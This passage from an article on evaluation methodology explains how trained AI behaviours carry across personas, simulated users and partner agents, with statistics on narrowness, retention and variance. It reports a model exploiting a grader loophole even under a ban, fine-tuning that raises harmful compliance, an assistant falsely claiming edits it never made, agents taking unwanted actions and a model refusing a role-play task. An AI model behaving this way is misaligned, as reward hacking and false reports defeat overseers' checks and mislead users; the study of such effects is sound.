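|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Trained model | 100% | 26.2% | 100% |

About a quarter of the learned effect remained under the safety prompt. The model answered in single words under these two prompts, so the results show how often it agreed to a harmful request, not how much harm its help would have done.

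Reward hacking carried over to other prompts even more fully. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on coding problems with a loophole in the grader. A program could earn full marks by supplying its own test function, as long as that function ran without an error. Under the training prompt, which described an expert Python programmer, the trained model exploited the loophole in 49.8% of its answers. The rate was 41.8% with no system prompt, 54.7% under a helpful-assistant prompt and 53.6% under a prompt forbidding reward hacking. The untrained model never exploited it. Narrowness for this row is −0.2, so the behaviour was about as common under the other prompts, including the ban, as under the training prompt.

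### Retention

A narrowness near zero can mean that a behaviour has spread to every persona, or that the model hardly learned it. Here are three invented models, each tested under its training persona and two others.

| | Training persona | Persona A | Persona B | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 20% | 10% | 65 |
| Model 2 | 85% | 80% | 75% | 7.5 |
| Model 3 | 10% | 8% | 6% | 3 |

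Model 1 has a narrow habit and Model 2 has a broad one. Model 3 has the lowest score, but only because it shows so little of the behaviour that it could hardly show less under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues therefore take a low score to mean a broad habit only when the behaviour remains strong under both the training prompt and the others.

Retention deals with the problem by measuring how much of the learned effect remains. For each persona, the gain is the trained model's rate minus the untrained model's rate. Then

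retention = mean gain under the other personas / gain under the training persona

Suppose the untrained model shows the behaviour 5% of the time under every persona. Model 1 gained 75 points under its training persona and an average of 10 under the others, so its retention is 10 / 75 = 13%. Retention is 72.5 / 80 = 91% for Model 2 and 2 / 5 = 40% for Model 3, whose learned behaviour no longer looks broad.

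The untrained rates can also change the conclusion about Model 2. If the untrained model showed the behaviour 70% of the time under persona A and 65% under persona B, training added only 10 points under each, and retention is 10 / 80 = 12.5%. Narrowness is still 7.5 because it uses only the trained model's rates.

Retention is unreliable when the model learned little. With 100 runs per rate, Model 3's gain of 5 points has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true gain could be zero, and dividing by it gives a meaningless retention figure. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* likewise warns that its own ratios become unstable as the underlying effect approaches zero. A tester should check that the model learned the behaviour under the training persona before quoting retention.

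Ceilings also make retention harder to interpret. Under the malicious prompt, the model that had learned to accept harmful requests accepted all of them, but the untrained model already accepted 76.1%. Training could add at most 23.9 points, so retention there is only 23.9 / 100 = 24%.

### A grid with the untrained row

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) includes a grid with all the numbers needed to calculate retention. The researchers trained Llama-2-7b-chat, now an old model, on school maths problems. The rows and columns are prompt templates, the fixed text around the user's message, rather than personas. However, one template, "safety chat" below, includes a system prompt asking for helpful, respectful, honest and safe answers. Each cell gives the average percentage of problems solved over three training runs.

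| Trained with | Plain text | Alpaca text | Plain chat | Alpaca chat | Safety chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.3 | 9.1 | 20.3 | 20.6 | 6.5 |
| Plain text | 33.0 | 27.0 | 31.9 | 27.0 | 23.8 |
| Alpaca text | 6.1 | 34.0 | 21.3 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Plain chat | 25.1 | 20.8 | 33.4 | 24.7 | 30.0 |
| Alpaca chat | 7.5 | 32.5 | 15.6 | 33.1 | 21.8 |
| Safety chat | 20.9 | 29.3 | 31.6 | 31.0 | 33.5 |

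Narrowness is similar for the two rows, at 8.2 points for plain chat and 13.1 for Alpaca text, but retention is 94% for plain chat and only 21% for Alpaca text. Retention differs so much because training with the Alpaca text template made the model worse than the untrained model under plain text (6.1% against 15.3%) and hardly better under plain chat, while training with plain chat helped under every template.

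The safety chat row has the lowest narrowness, 5.3 points, because the trained model did well under most templates. Its retention is only 44% because the untrained model scored just 6.5% with the safety prompt, which left far more to gain there than under any other template. The rates are more useful for judging what users will get and the gains for judging how far the training carried, but either summary can mislead without the full grid.

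Both models trained on an Alpaca template did badly when tested with plain text, whereas the other three solved 21% to 33% of the problems. Models can therefore do reasonably well with plain text, and something about training with the Alpaca wording caused the low scores. A tester who had trained only one of these models could not have worked this out.

### The worst persona

Lyu and colleagues were mainly interested in a side effect of training on harmless maths problems: the models became more likely to answer harmful requests. They measured this with a second grid. The model trained with plain chat gave fully harmful answers to 11.0% of 400 harmful requests when tested with that same template, up from 2.75% before training. Under the other four templates the rates were 34.1%, 33.5%, 20.5% and 1.1%, averaging 22.3%.

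That average describes none of the four. The 1.1% came from the safety chat template and supports the paper's main finding that developers can train without a safety prompt and then add one when they deploy the model. The same model solved 30.0% of the maths problems under that template, so the skill carried over without most of the harm. A developer who deployed the model with the plain text template would have had an unsafe product, and the average would have understated the harm.

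The worst case should therefore be reported alongside the mean. It is the persona with the lowest rate of a wanted behaviour, or the highest rate of an unwanted one. For example, two coding agents might both run the tests in an average of 64% of jobs across five held-out personas. The first agent's rates could be 66%, 65%, 64%, 63% and 62%, and the second's 78%, 77%, 76%, 75% and 14%. The company could ship the second agent after fixing its behaviour under one persona, but without that fix, a customer who wrote that persona would get an agent that rarely checks its work.

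The lowest of many measured rates will look worse than that persona's true rate, because a persona ranks lowest partly by chance. If an agent ran the tests in exactly 70% of jobs under each of 20 personas, and the company tried 50 jobs per persona, the lowest observed rate would typically be about 58%. So the company should test the lowest-scoring persona again on new jobs and report the new rate.

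### Eight personas are a sample of eight

Suppose the company evaluates its coding agent under eight held-out personas, with 50 jobs each, and finds that the agent runs the tests in 50%, 58%, 64%, 70%, 74%, 78%, 82% and 84% of jobs. The mean is 70% and the standard deviation of the eight rates is 12 points. The company wants to know how close 70% is likely to be to the average over all the personas its customers might write.

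The 50 runs under a terse persona all share the effect of terseness on the agent, so the company learns a lot from them about that persona and very little about the next customer's. For a claim about personas in general, it has eight observations, and the standard error is 12 / √8 = 4.2 points. Treating all 400 runs as independent would give a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or 2.3 points. With only eight observations, the 95% interval should use the t distribution, which multiplies the standard error by 2.36 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is then 60% to 80%, whereas pooling the runs would give about 66% to 74%.

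*scBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological data analysis, uses this two-step calculation. It averages three runs within each of its 394 tasks, then computes a t interval from the 394 averages.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the general formula for tasks and repeated attempts. With personas in place of tasks, it is

variance of the mean = (τ² + σ²/N) / M

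where M is the number of personas, N is the number of runs under each, τ² is the variance of the true rates between personas and σ² is the average variance between runs under the same persona. More runs shrink only the σ² term, while more personas shrink both. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 points. Pooling the attempts gave 2.5 points, which is 2.93 times too small.

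The error can be as large with real data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated the standard errors for Anthropic models on tests with grouped questions to allow for the grouping. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, where many questions share a passage, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H, another reading test. The effect of grouping therefore has to be estimated from the data, which can be done with *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations.

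In the coding example, run-to-run noise accounts for about 40 of the 143 squared points of variance between the eight rates. The true rates therefore have a standard deviation of about 10 points, and the company can work out what results other designs would have given.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 personas, 50 runs each | 400 | 4.2 |
| 8 personas, 500 runs each | 4,000 | 3.6 |
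| 16 personas, 25 runs each | 400 | 3.4 |
| 40 personas, 10 runs each | 400 | 2.7 |

Doubling the number of personas while keeping the total number of runs the same helps more than increasing the runs tenfold. But ten runs are too few to learn much about any one persona, so a company that also cares about the worst case needs a second round on the personas that did badly.

Temperature controls how random a model's output is, but lowering it is a poor way to reduce noise between runs. Miller shows that doing so can shift the average score, or turn noise between runs into larger differences between questions, which rerunning the test cannot remove.

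Narrowness needs its own confidence interval because the rate under the training persona is also an estimate. If that rate is 88% from 50 runs, its standard error is 4.6 points. Narrowness is then 18 points, with a standard error of √(4.6² + 4.2²) = 6.2. The training persona has as much weight in this calculation as the other eight combined, so it should get more runs. With 400, the standard error of narrowness would fall to 4.5. If every persona gets the same jobs, the company can reduce the error further by comparing personas job by job, because the difficulty shared across personas then cancels out.

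### A fixed menu of personas

If customers can only choose from a menu of eight personas, there is no wider population to estimate, and differences between the personas are no longer a source of error. The only remaining error comes from noise between runs, which gives the 70% a standard error of 2.2 points, close to the figure from pooling. Pooling is therefore reasonable for describing these eight personas, but it badly understates the uncertainty about any others.

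*New Report*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, makes the same distinction for benchmark questions. It separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The second has wider intervals, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. A persona test should likewise state whether its interval applies only to the listed personas or also to similar ones.

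### Other things that vary

Personas are not the only sample in the test. The company also chose 50 jobs out of all the jobs customers might bring, and if an LLM judge scores the answers, it chose a judge. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests and human raters, handles several such choices at once. It calls each of them a facet and estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each facet and from their combinations. For personas and jobs, the variance of the mean is

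σ²(persona)/P + σ²(job)/J + σ²(persona × job)/(P·J) + σ²(run)/(P·J·R)

with P personas, J jobs and R runs of each job under each persona. The persona × job term covers cases such as a persona that makes the agent careless only on database work. Each term shrinks only with the numbers beneath it, so no quantity of jobs will reduce the persona term.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a close parallel on 22 agent benchmarks. The neglected facet was the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Each of the nine benchmarks in their main dataset had results from only two or three scaffolds. They estimated each benchmark's reliability in ranking the underlying models at between 0.148 and 0.841, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even unlimited similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097, because the uncertainty came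 from having so few scaffolds. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold were far more reliable, at 0.935 or above, for the same reason that a fixed set of personas gives a tighter interval.

Persona won't always be the largest source of variance. In a safety test with three LLM judges, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and disagreement between judges over particular answers for another 16.7%, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. However, his prompts were rewordings with the same meaning, whereas personas are supposed to differ. The prompt's share of the variance also depends on what is measured. In *Within-Model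 vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the answers were, but only 4% of the variance in how much the models produced.

Messing advises running a small pilot, estimating the terms and spending the rest of the budget on whichever is largest. For the coding agent, the pilot could use six personas and ten jobs, with two runs of each combination. A program can check the logs to see whether the agent ran tests, so this behaviour needs no judge.

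### No failures in 20 personas

The company may care more about how many customers will get an agent that fails than about the average. Suppose it draws 20 personas at random from its customers' prompts and decides beforehand that the agent fails under a persona if it runs the tests in fewer than 60% of jobs. The agent passes under all 20.

If a share f of all the customers' personas would make the agent fail, the chance that 20 random draws miss every one of them is (1 − f)²⁰, which falls to 5% when f is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.139. So if the agent passes with all 20 personas, the usual 95% upper bound on the share that would make it fail is about 14%. To get the bound below 5%, the company would need 59 passes in a row, and to get it below 1%, 299. Running more jobs per persona doesn't lower the bound, but with too few jobs a failing persona may pass by luck.

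The calculation depends on drawing the personas at random. Personas that testers write themselves reflect only what testers think of. Milletarì and Kundu make the related point that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Zhao and colleagues' prompts, which include an angel, a cyborg and the echo of extinct societies, are useful for comparing one training prompt with another, but an average over them doesn't estimate what would happen under the prompts that businesses write. A company can sample from its customers' real prompts, but if it has no customers, it should describe how it chose its personas and not quote a bound.

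### Reporting the result

It is most useful to publish the full grid, or the single row if there is only one trained model, alongside the untrained rates. Readers can calculate narrowness, retention and the worst case from the grid, but they can't reconstruct the grid from any of those figures. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. For a persona test, that means reporting the number of personas next to the number of runs, because a test with 400 runs but only eight personas is smaller than the run count suggests.

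For the coding agent, the summary above the grid might read: "The agent ran the tests in 70% of jobs under eight held-out personas, each given the same 50 jobs (95% interval for similar personas: 60% to 80%). Under the training persona, it ran them in 88%. The untrained model's rates were 10% under the held-out personas and 8% under the training persona, so the gain under the held-out personas was 75% of the gain under the training persona. The lowest rate was 50%, under the terse persona." If the company trained the agent more than once, it should also give the spread between training runs. In Lyu and colleagues' maths grid, the standard deviation across three runs was below 1 point in some cells and nearly 3 in others.

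The report should also name the prompts that the average leaves out, because this choice can change the result substantially. For the model that learned to accept harmful requests, Zhao and colleagues' rule leaves out the malicious prompt. The safety prompt is then the only other prompt, and narrowness is 100 − 26.2 = 73.8 points. Including the malicious prompt lowers narrowness to 36.9 points.

Their rule is also one-sided because it removes prompts that request the behaviour but not prompts that forbid it. The goblin average for the models trained as a helpful assistant includes a prompt that forbids talking about goblins. This is only one of 17 prompts, so it can have raised narrowness for the Qwen model by at most about 2.5 points, but a single prohibition could raise it far more in a test with five personas. The company should set the rule before it sees any results, apply it to both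 requests and prohibitions, and include the rates for the excluded prompts in the grid, marked as excluded.

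## Testing an agent against users of different kinds

A persona test can also keep the agent's instructions fixed and vary the user. Few companies can find thousands of people to talk to an unfinished agent, so another language model usually simulates the user.

τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, shows how such a test runs. The user simulator's system prompt describes a customer who wants, say, a cheaper desk lamp, and includes the order number and other facts that only the customer knows. The agent has the shop's rules and the tools for changing orders, but it can't see the customer's instructions. The simulator writes the first message. The agent replies or uses a tool, the simulator writes the next message in response, and they continue until the customer leaves or the conversation reaches a turn limit. A fixed rule then decides whether the agent succeeded, for example by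 checking that the right lamp is on the order.

A model trained to be a helpful assistant plays the customer, and it makes an unusually helpful customer. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) compared the benchmark's default simulator with people who did the same retail tasks. The table also includes simulated customers from the paper's own method, Persona Policies.

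| Average | People | Default simulator | Persona Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 9.2 | 54.6 | 11.4 |
| Words in first message | 20 | 72 | 13 |
| Rate of polite wording | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Rate of formal wording | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

A customer who opens with 72 words can give a name, an order number and a reason at once. An agent trained with simulated customers like this gets little practice at asking for a missing order number, answering someone who doubts what it says, or starting again when the customer changes their mind. Testing with the same simulator won't reveal the problem, because those situations rarely arise there either.

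Chopra and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-4-31B, an open model, on successful conversations with the default simulator. The fine-tuned model completed 67.5% of the retail test tasks with that simulator, but an average of only 21.3% with four difficult kinds of customer (sceptical, incoherent, impatient and confused). The original model scored 65.0% and 18.1%, so the gap existed before fine-tuning, which barely narrowed it.

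### Persona Policies

Persona Policies, published in May 2026, adds only a description of the customer's manner to the simulator's prompt. The customer might be a distracted commuter who answers one question at a time, or a sceptic who worries about privacy. In each version, the customer still wants the same lamp and knows the same facts, and the rule for success is unchanged.

A Python program writes these personas in two stages. First, a language model proposes up to ten customers for a task, along with each one's traits. It proposes them together so that they differ from one another. The model then expands each proposal into detailed instructions for the simulator. Chopra and colleagues searched for a version of this program whose customers behaved like people, rather than writing the final version by hand, so they needed a way to score behaviour.

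They reduced each conversation to 19 numbers, which they call a behavioural fingerprint. All of them come from the customer's messages:

- Eight describe style, such as words per message and how often the customer sends a very short reply.
- Three describe how the customer gives information, such as the share of order numbers and dates that arrive in the first message.
- Five describe how the customer handles uncertainty, such as how often they ask what something means or reject what the agent has told them.
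- Three describe reactions to trouble, such as blaming the agent or trying a different approach.

The first score is human-likeness. A classifier learns to tell the fingerprints of real conversations from those of the default simulator, and the score is the average probability it gives to "human". A simulator could fool this classifier by behaving in some strange way that resembles neither people nor the default simulator, so there is a second score, coverage. It compares the group of simulated conversations for a task with a collection of real ones:

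coverage = 1 − (a + b) / 2d

Here a is the average distance from each real fingerprint to the nearest simulated one, b is the average distance from each simulated fingerprint to the nearest real one, and d is the average distance between two real ones. Negative results count as zero. If a = 3, b = 1 and d = 5, coverage is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Ten copies of one typical customer would give a small b but a large a, because unusual real people would be far from all of them, while ten bizarre customers would give a large b.

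The search starts with a program that contains four persona traits: terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous. A language model edits the program, which then writes 5 to 10 personas for each of five training tasks. Each persona has a full conversation with the agent. Another model reads some of the best and worst conversations and writes a critique to guide the next edit. To avoid settling on one type of customer, the search keeps the best program for each range of human-likeness and coverage. It runs for at most 70 rounds, and the final results come from tasks not used in the search.

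The instructions became more concrete over time. The first program specified a terse customer, and later ones had the simulator leave the order number out of the opening message. The four starting traits don't explain the difficult behaviour, because a search that began with polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient customers produced a similar mix and scored slightly higher.

With one of the simulator models on the retail tasks, human-likeness rose from 0.11 for the default simulator to 0.78, and coverage rose from 0.05 to 0.60. People scored 0.95 on human-likeness and 0.61 on coverage. However, the coverage score for people is for groups of three conversations, while the simulator had ten per task. A larger group has more chances to land near each real person, so the simulator is further behind on coverage than the difference in scores. Simply asking a language model for ten personas gave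 0.29 for human-likeness and 0.10 for coverage, so a tester who does that will probably get ten similar customers.

The search was also optimising these scores, and a high score can hide large differences. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the final simulator's human-likeness was 0.99, the same as for people. On a separate measure, which compares the average of each feature with the human average on a scale from 0 to 100, people scored 81.4 and the simulator 49.7. The final simulator's handling of clarification was slightly less human-like than the default simulator's.

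### What people made of it

Chopra and colleagues therefore asked people to judge whether the customers were human. After removing four participants who failed an attention check, they had 16 annotators and 87 retail conversations. The annotators, who did not know who or what had played each customer, labelled the Persona Policies customers human 80.4% of the time, the real people 80.0% and the default simulator 46.5%. So they could not tell the Persona Policies customers from real people, but this doesn't show that those customers are as difficult for the agent as real people are.

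The more important test was whether an agent trained with these simulated customers does better with real ones. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-4-31B on conversations with the default simulator and another on a mixture of those and Persona Policies conversations, for the same number of steps. Then 36 people, who did not know which copy they were talking to, completed 239 chats on 30 retail and airline tasks.

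The first copy succeeded in 29.5% of chats and the second in 36.4%, a difference of 6.9 percentage points. The paper's abstract describes this as a 23% improvement, which is relative to the copy trained on the default simulator, not to the original model. If the chats were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +19 points, so the gain could be chance. The researchers also compared the copies within each task and estimated that the second had about twice the odds of success. The raw rates give only 1.4 times the odds, so the estimate depends heavily on the within-task comparison.

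The second copy's behaviour changed in the desired direction. It used 4.98 tools per chat instead of 7.93, and participants reported unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats instead of 18.6%. It also took slightly more turns, which is consistent with having learned to ask before acting.

The results with the four difficult simulated customers are just as tentative. On the retail tasks, adding Persona Policies conversations to the training raised average success from 21.3% to 25.0%. The rates are consistent with one attempt at each of the 40 test tasks per type of customer, so the gain would be six extra successes in 160 attempts, five of them with the confused customer. On the airline tasks, the paper reports an average of 40.0% for the copy trained only on the default simulator, but that copy's four results average 33.8%. The improvement to 41.3% is therefore 7.5 points, rather than the 1.3 implied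 by the reported average.

### Holding out the users

Keeping some user personas out of training is as useful as keeping out some agent personas, because an agent may learn the quirks of the one model it practised with. Phan, Huynh and colleagues tested this in *MIMESIS* (October 2026) by changing the user in training and then evaluating the agents with nine other models in the user's role.

MIMESIS is a language model trained to play users. It learned from 21.2 million examples of what people wrote next in conversations, and from 2,155 conversations in which people also reported what they were thinking. It then learned, through reinforcement learning, 13 habits that make real users difficult, such as judging an answer by a standard they never mentioned or adding requirements halfway through.

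The researchers trained one copy of a small agent, Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS. They trained both copies in five environments, including a travel task and a customer-service task, and tested them in those five and three new ones. The table gives each agent's overall score with five of the nine test users and its mean over all nine.

| Test user | Untrained agent | Trained with GPT-5.5 | Trained with MIMESIS |
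|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 19.4 | 26.9 | 31.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.1 | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.5 | 26.3 | 30.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.1 | 24.5 | 28.2 |
| Osim-8B | 19.8 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Mean of all nine | 18.5 | 26.1 | 29.5 |

The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher than the other agent with every test user, including GPT-5.6, the one most closely related to the model the other agent trained with. Another method, which turns the simulated user's private thoughts into coaching notes during training, raised the mean to 31.1. The tables don't include scores with GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the user, so readers can't calculate how much of its gain each agent kept when the user changed.

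PersuadeGym, a persuasion task, was one of the five training environments. Yet with all eight test users that would play the role, the agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored lower on it than the untrained agent. With Claude Sonnet 5, for example, the score fell from 54.8 to 38.5. The agent may have learned ways of persuading GPT-5.5 that don't work on other users, or training may have made it worse at persuasion in general. The agent trained with MIMESIS improved with four of the eight users and got worse with three.

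New environments caused less trouble. The agent trained with MIMESIS beat the untrained agent in 26 of the 27 combinations of nine users and three unseen environments. The one trained with GPT-5.5 did so in 20, and all seven failures were in the same environment.

### New preferences and a harder task

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave simulated users preferences about how the agent should communicate. For instance, one user wants questions only at the start, and another wants them in JSON, a structured data format. The agent trained with 12 such preferences, and the test included 8 new ones.

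The agent's main task was to find the functions in a codebase that a programmer would need to change to fix a reported problem. A language model had made the reports vague, but the simulated user knew the original details and the agent could ask for them. Reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for correct answers and for following the user's preference. The agent got a small bonus if the user could answer all its questions from the original report, and a penalty for each question that took more effort to answer than that.

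GPT-5-Nano played the user during training. Sun and colleagues then tried four other models in the role.

| Simulated user | Task score | Only easy questions | Followed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano (training) | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5 | 58.1 | 89.5 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 56.7 | 85.6 | 83.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.7 | 86.9 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.7 | 74.9 | 92.1 |

The task score hardly changed, because it compares the agent's answer with a known list of functions. The other two columns vary by more than 12 points, but a different simulator may have marked the same behaviour differently. The simulated user also decides how much effort a question takes, and a language model judges whether the agent followed 14 of the 20 preferences. A tester can separate differences in the agent's behaviour from differences in marking by scoring every conversation with one fixed judge, whichever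 model plays the user.

The agent got better at following the eight unseen preferences during training. When it was trained without the reward for following preferences, it improved for about 100 steps and then got worse. The decline was clearest for the JSON preference, where adherence fell from about 100% to 30%. The model could already follow that preference before training, and training on the task alone made it do so less often.

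In the harder task, the agent had to repair the code as well as find the right functions. With vague reports, success rose from 29% before training to about 36% after, and the agent went from asking 0.1 questions per session to 1.8. With precise reports, where there was little to ask about, success fell from 55.8% to about 53%. So the habit of asking carried over to the new task and helped when information was missing.

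### Which change costs the most

These studies use different agents and measures, so the drops below are only roughly comparable.

| Change | Agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default customer to four difficult types | Trained with default simulator | 67.5% | 21.3% |
| Default customer to four difficult types | Also trained with Persona Policies | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| Precise to vague request, code repair | Sun and colleagues' agent | about 53% | about 36% |
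| GPT-5-Nano to four other models as user | Sun and colleagues' agent | 56.3 | 54.7 to 58.1 |

Changing how the simulated user behaves lowered the agent's performance far more than changing which model plays the user. A company that tests its agent with five different models as the user, all with the default prompt, may therefore get stable results and still know little about how the agent handles a terse customer.

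The drop of nearly 50 points may be exaggerated, though. The four difficult customers are language models following hand-written prompts, and Phan and colleagues cite research which found that models overact such instructions, to a degree that varies by model. A real impatient customer is therefore probably easier to serve than a simulated one.

### Simulated users are not people

An agent's success rate with simulated users can be far from its success rate with people. Phan and colleagues tested a fixed GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when one of three leading models played the customer. With two small open models as customers, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with people, so a developer could report a rate as low as 48% or as high as 84% for the same agent, depending on which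 model played the customer.

Changing the simulator can alter the ranking of agents as well as their scores, and Chopra and colleagues cite several studies in which it did. In a mild example from the MIMESIS results, an agent trained by another method, InfoPO, scored above the agent trained with GPT-5.5 under six of the nine test users and below it under the other three. The gap was never more than 1.7 points, and the larger advantage of training with MIMESIS held under all nine. A company choosing between two agents with similar scores should therefore try several simulators, since the ranking may depend on which one it uses.

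A simulator can also fail outright, as when Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in PersuadeGym and every agent scored zero. A tester who looked only at the average scores would have attributed this failure to the agents.

A simulated user may also fail to act on its persona. In AgentPersonaBench's test of hidden traits, the best result was full adherence 84.7% of the time. If an "impatient" customer calmly answers ten questions, the agent's success is not evidence that it can handle impatience. Testers should check the customer's side of the transcript before they interpret the agent's side.

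### Calibrating the simulator

The usual reply to these objections is that a tester can measure how far each simulator differs from people and choose a close match. Style alone is a poor guide, so the tester should also compare how often the same agent succeeds with the simulator and with people. The standard measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, the tester groups tasks by difficulty, takes the absolute difference between the two success rates in each group, and averages the differences, weighting each group by its number of tasks.

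Suppose an agent has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. It succeeds in 80% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones with people, and in 90% and 15% with the simulator. Its overall success rate is 60% in both cases, but the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. The simulator makes the easy tasks too easy and the hard ones too hard, and these errors cancel out in the overall rate.

On τ-bench, Phan and colleagues found an error of 0.069 for MIMESIS, 0.188 for GPT-5.5 and 0.208 for Claude Opus 5. Comparing people with other people gave 0.081, so MIMESIS was as close as anyone could expect. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, matched people's communication style more closely than MIMESIS did but had an error of 0.469, so a tester choosing between the two by style would have picked the one with the larger error.

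One limit of calibration is that the human data can come from people playing a role. In the τ-bench comparison, people played customers from a script. In Chopra and colleagues' live study, cards on the screen suggested what the character might want or feel next, and a chat ended if the agent took more than 90 seconds to reply. Such participants are more realistic than a language model, but they have no real purchase to exchange and no money at stake. A company with a new product may not have even this data, and a simulator calibrated on shop customers may not behave like programmers.

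A simulator can also match people well on average and still misrepresent individuals. One τ-bench customer is reluctant to share personal details. The person who played him asked why the agent needed his name and postcode, then gave them. Playing the same customer, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave identifying details without hesitation. MIMESIS refused throughout and asked for a transfer, so the agent could not succeed.

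In another conversation, an assistant told an English learner that it had added missing commas, although it had added none. The real learner thanked it, and so did MIMESIS, but three leading models playing the learner pointed out the mistake. An agent that makes such mistakes would face far more complaints in a test with those models than from real learners, who may believe it.

Realism also depends on who is judging. Annotators could not tell Chopra and colleagues' simulated customers from people. But when the researchers represented the messages with a general-purpose text model instead of the 19 features, real people's messages were clearly separate from every simulator's. Phan and colleagues had a language model judge whether conversations were real, and it was right about 89% of the time even for MIMESIS, the hardest to detect.

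An agent can also show the habit it was trained for with simulated users but not with real ones. Sun and colleagues had 33 programmers work with their trained agent, the model it was trained from, and GPT-5 in 300 sessions. The trained agent had almost never asked simulated users questions that took much effort to answer, but it asked the programmers more of these questions than either of the other agents did. Some participants complained of excessive or generic questions. The trained agent's average rating was 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5.

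## Pairing agents that were trained separately

Two agents that train together can come to rely on each other's habits, much as an agent can come to rely on one simulated user. Suppose the company trains its coding agent alongside a second agent that reviews its changes. The two might come to treat a message that doesn't mention tests as a sign that the tests passed. A different reviewer would take the same message to mean that nobody had run them. The original pair scores well, but partly because of a convention that no other reviewer knows.

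Researchers test whether an agent's behaviour depends on its training partner by changing the partner. In self-play, an agent plays with the partner it trained with, often a copy of itself. In cross-play, it plays with an agent from a separate training run. If its score is about as high in cross-play as in self-play, the agent has mostly learned the task. A much lower cross-play score means it has learned a convention that works only with its training partner.

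### The lever game

The simplest example comes from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020). Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner you have never met, with no chance to practise. In the example, two players who can't communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they score the points it is worth, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

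In self-play training, the two players might both settle on the fourth lever and earn 1 point every time. In another training run, they might settle on the seventh. The nine levers are interchangeable, so two separately trained agents choose the same one with probability 1/9, and their expected score is 0.11.

The 0.9 lever is the only one that a player can single out without prior agreement. Two strangers who both choose it for this reason earn 0.9 every time. But it earns nothing with an ordinary self-play agent, which will have settled on a lever that pays 1. Choosing the 0.9 lever therefore makes sense only if the partner was also designed to play with strangers. A tester who compared only self-play scores would choose the wrong agent, because the ordinary agent scores 1 with a copy of itself and the agent that picks the 0.9 lever scores 0.9.

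### Filling in the matrix

To run a cross-play test, a researcher trains the agent several times with different seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's starting weights. Each agent then plays with every other agent, and the scores form a matrix like the persona grid, with partners instead of test personas. Here are the scores for four self-play agents that happened to learn levers 2, 5, 5 and 8.

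| | Agent 1 (lever 2) | Agent 2 (lever 5) | Agent 3 (lever 5) | Agent 4 (lever 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In many games the two players have different roles, such as moving first or second, so each pair plays both ways round. If J(A, B) is the average score when A takes the first role and B the second, then

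cross-play score of A and B = [J(A, B) + J(B, A)] / 2

With S seeds, the summary figures are

mean self-play = sum of the diagonal cells / S

mean cross-play = sum of the other cells / [S × (S − 1)]

gap = mean self-play − mean cross-play

For the four lever agents, mean self-play is 4/4 = 1, mean cross-play is 2/12 = 0.17 and the gap is 0.83.

The gap is calculated by the same subtraction as narrowness, but comparing partners instead of personas, and it has the same weakness. Agents that can't play the game at all score badly with every partner, so their gap is close to zero. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by discarding any version of an agent whose average self-play score is below a threshold.

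Four seeds are too few to estimate cross-play reliably. Each pair of lever agents scores either 0 or 1, and there is a 46% chance that no two of the four agents match, which would give a cross-play estimate of 0 instead of 0.11. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores also tended to cluster around several values in harder games, so a small set of seeds can miss some of the clusters.

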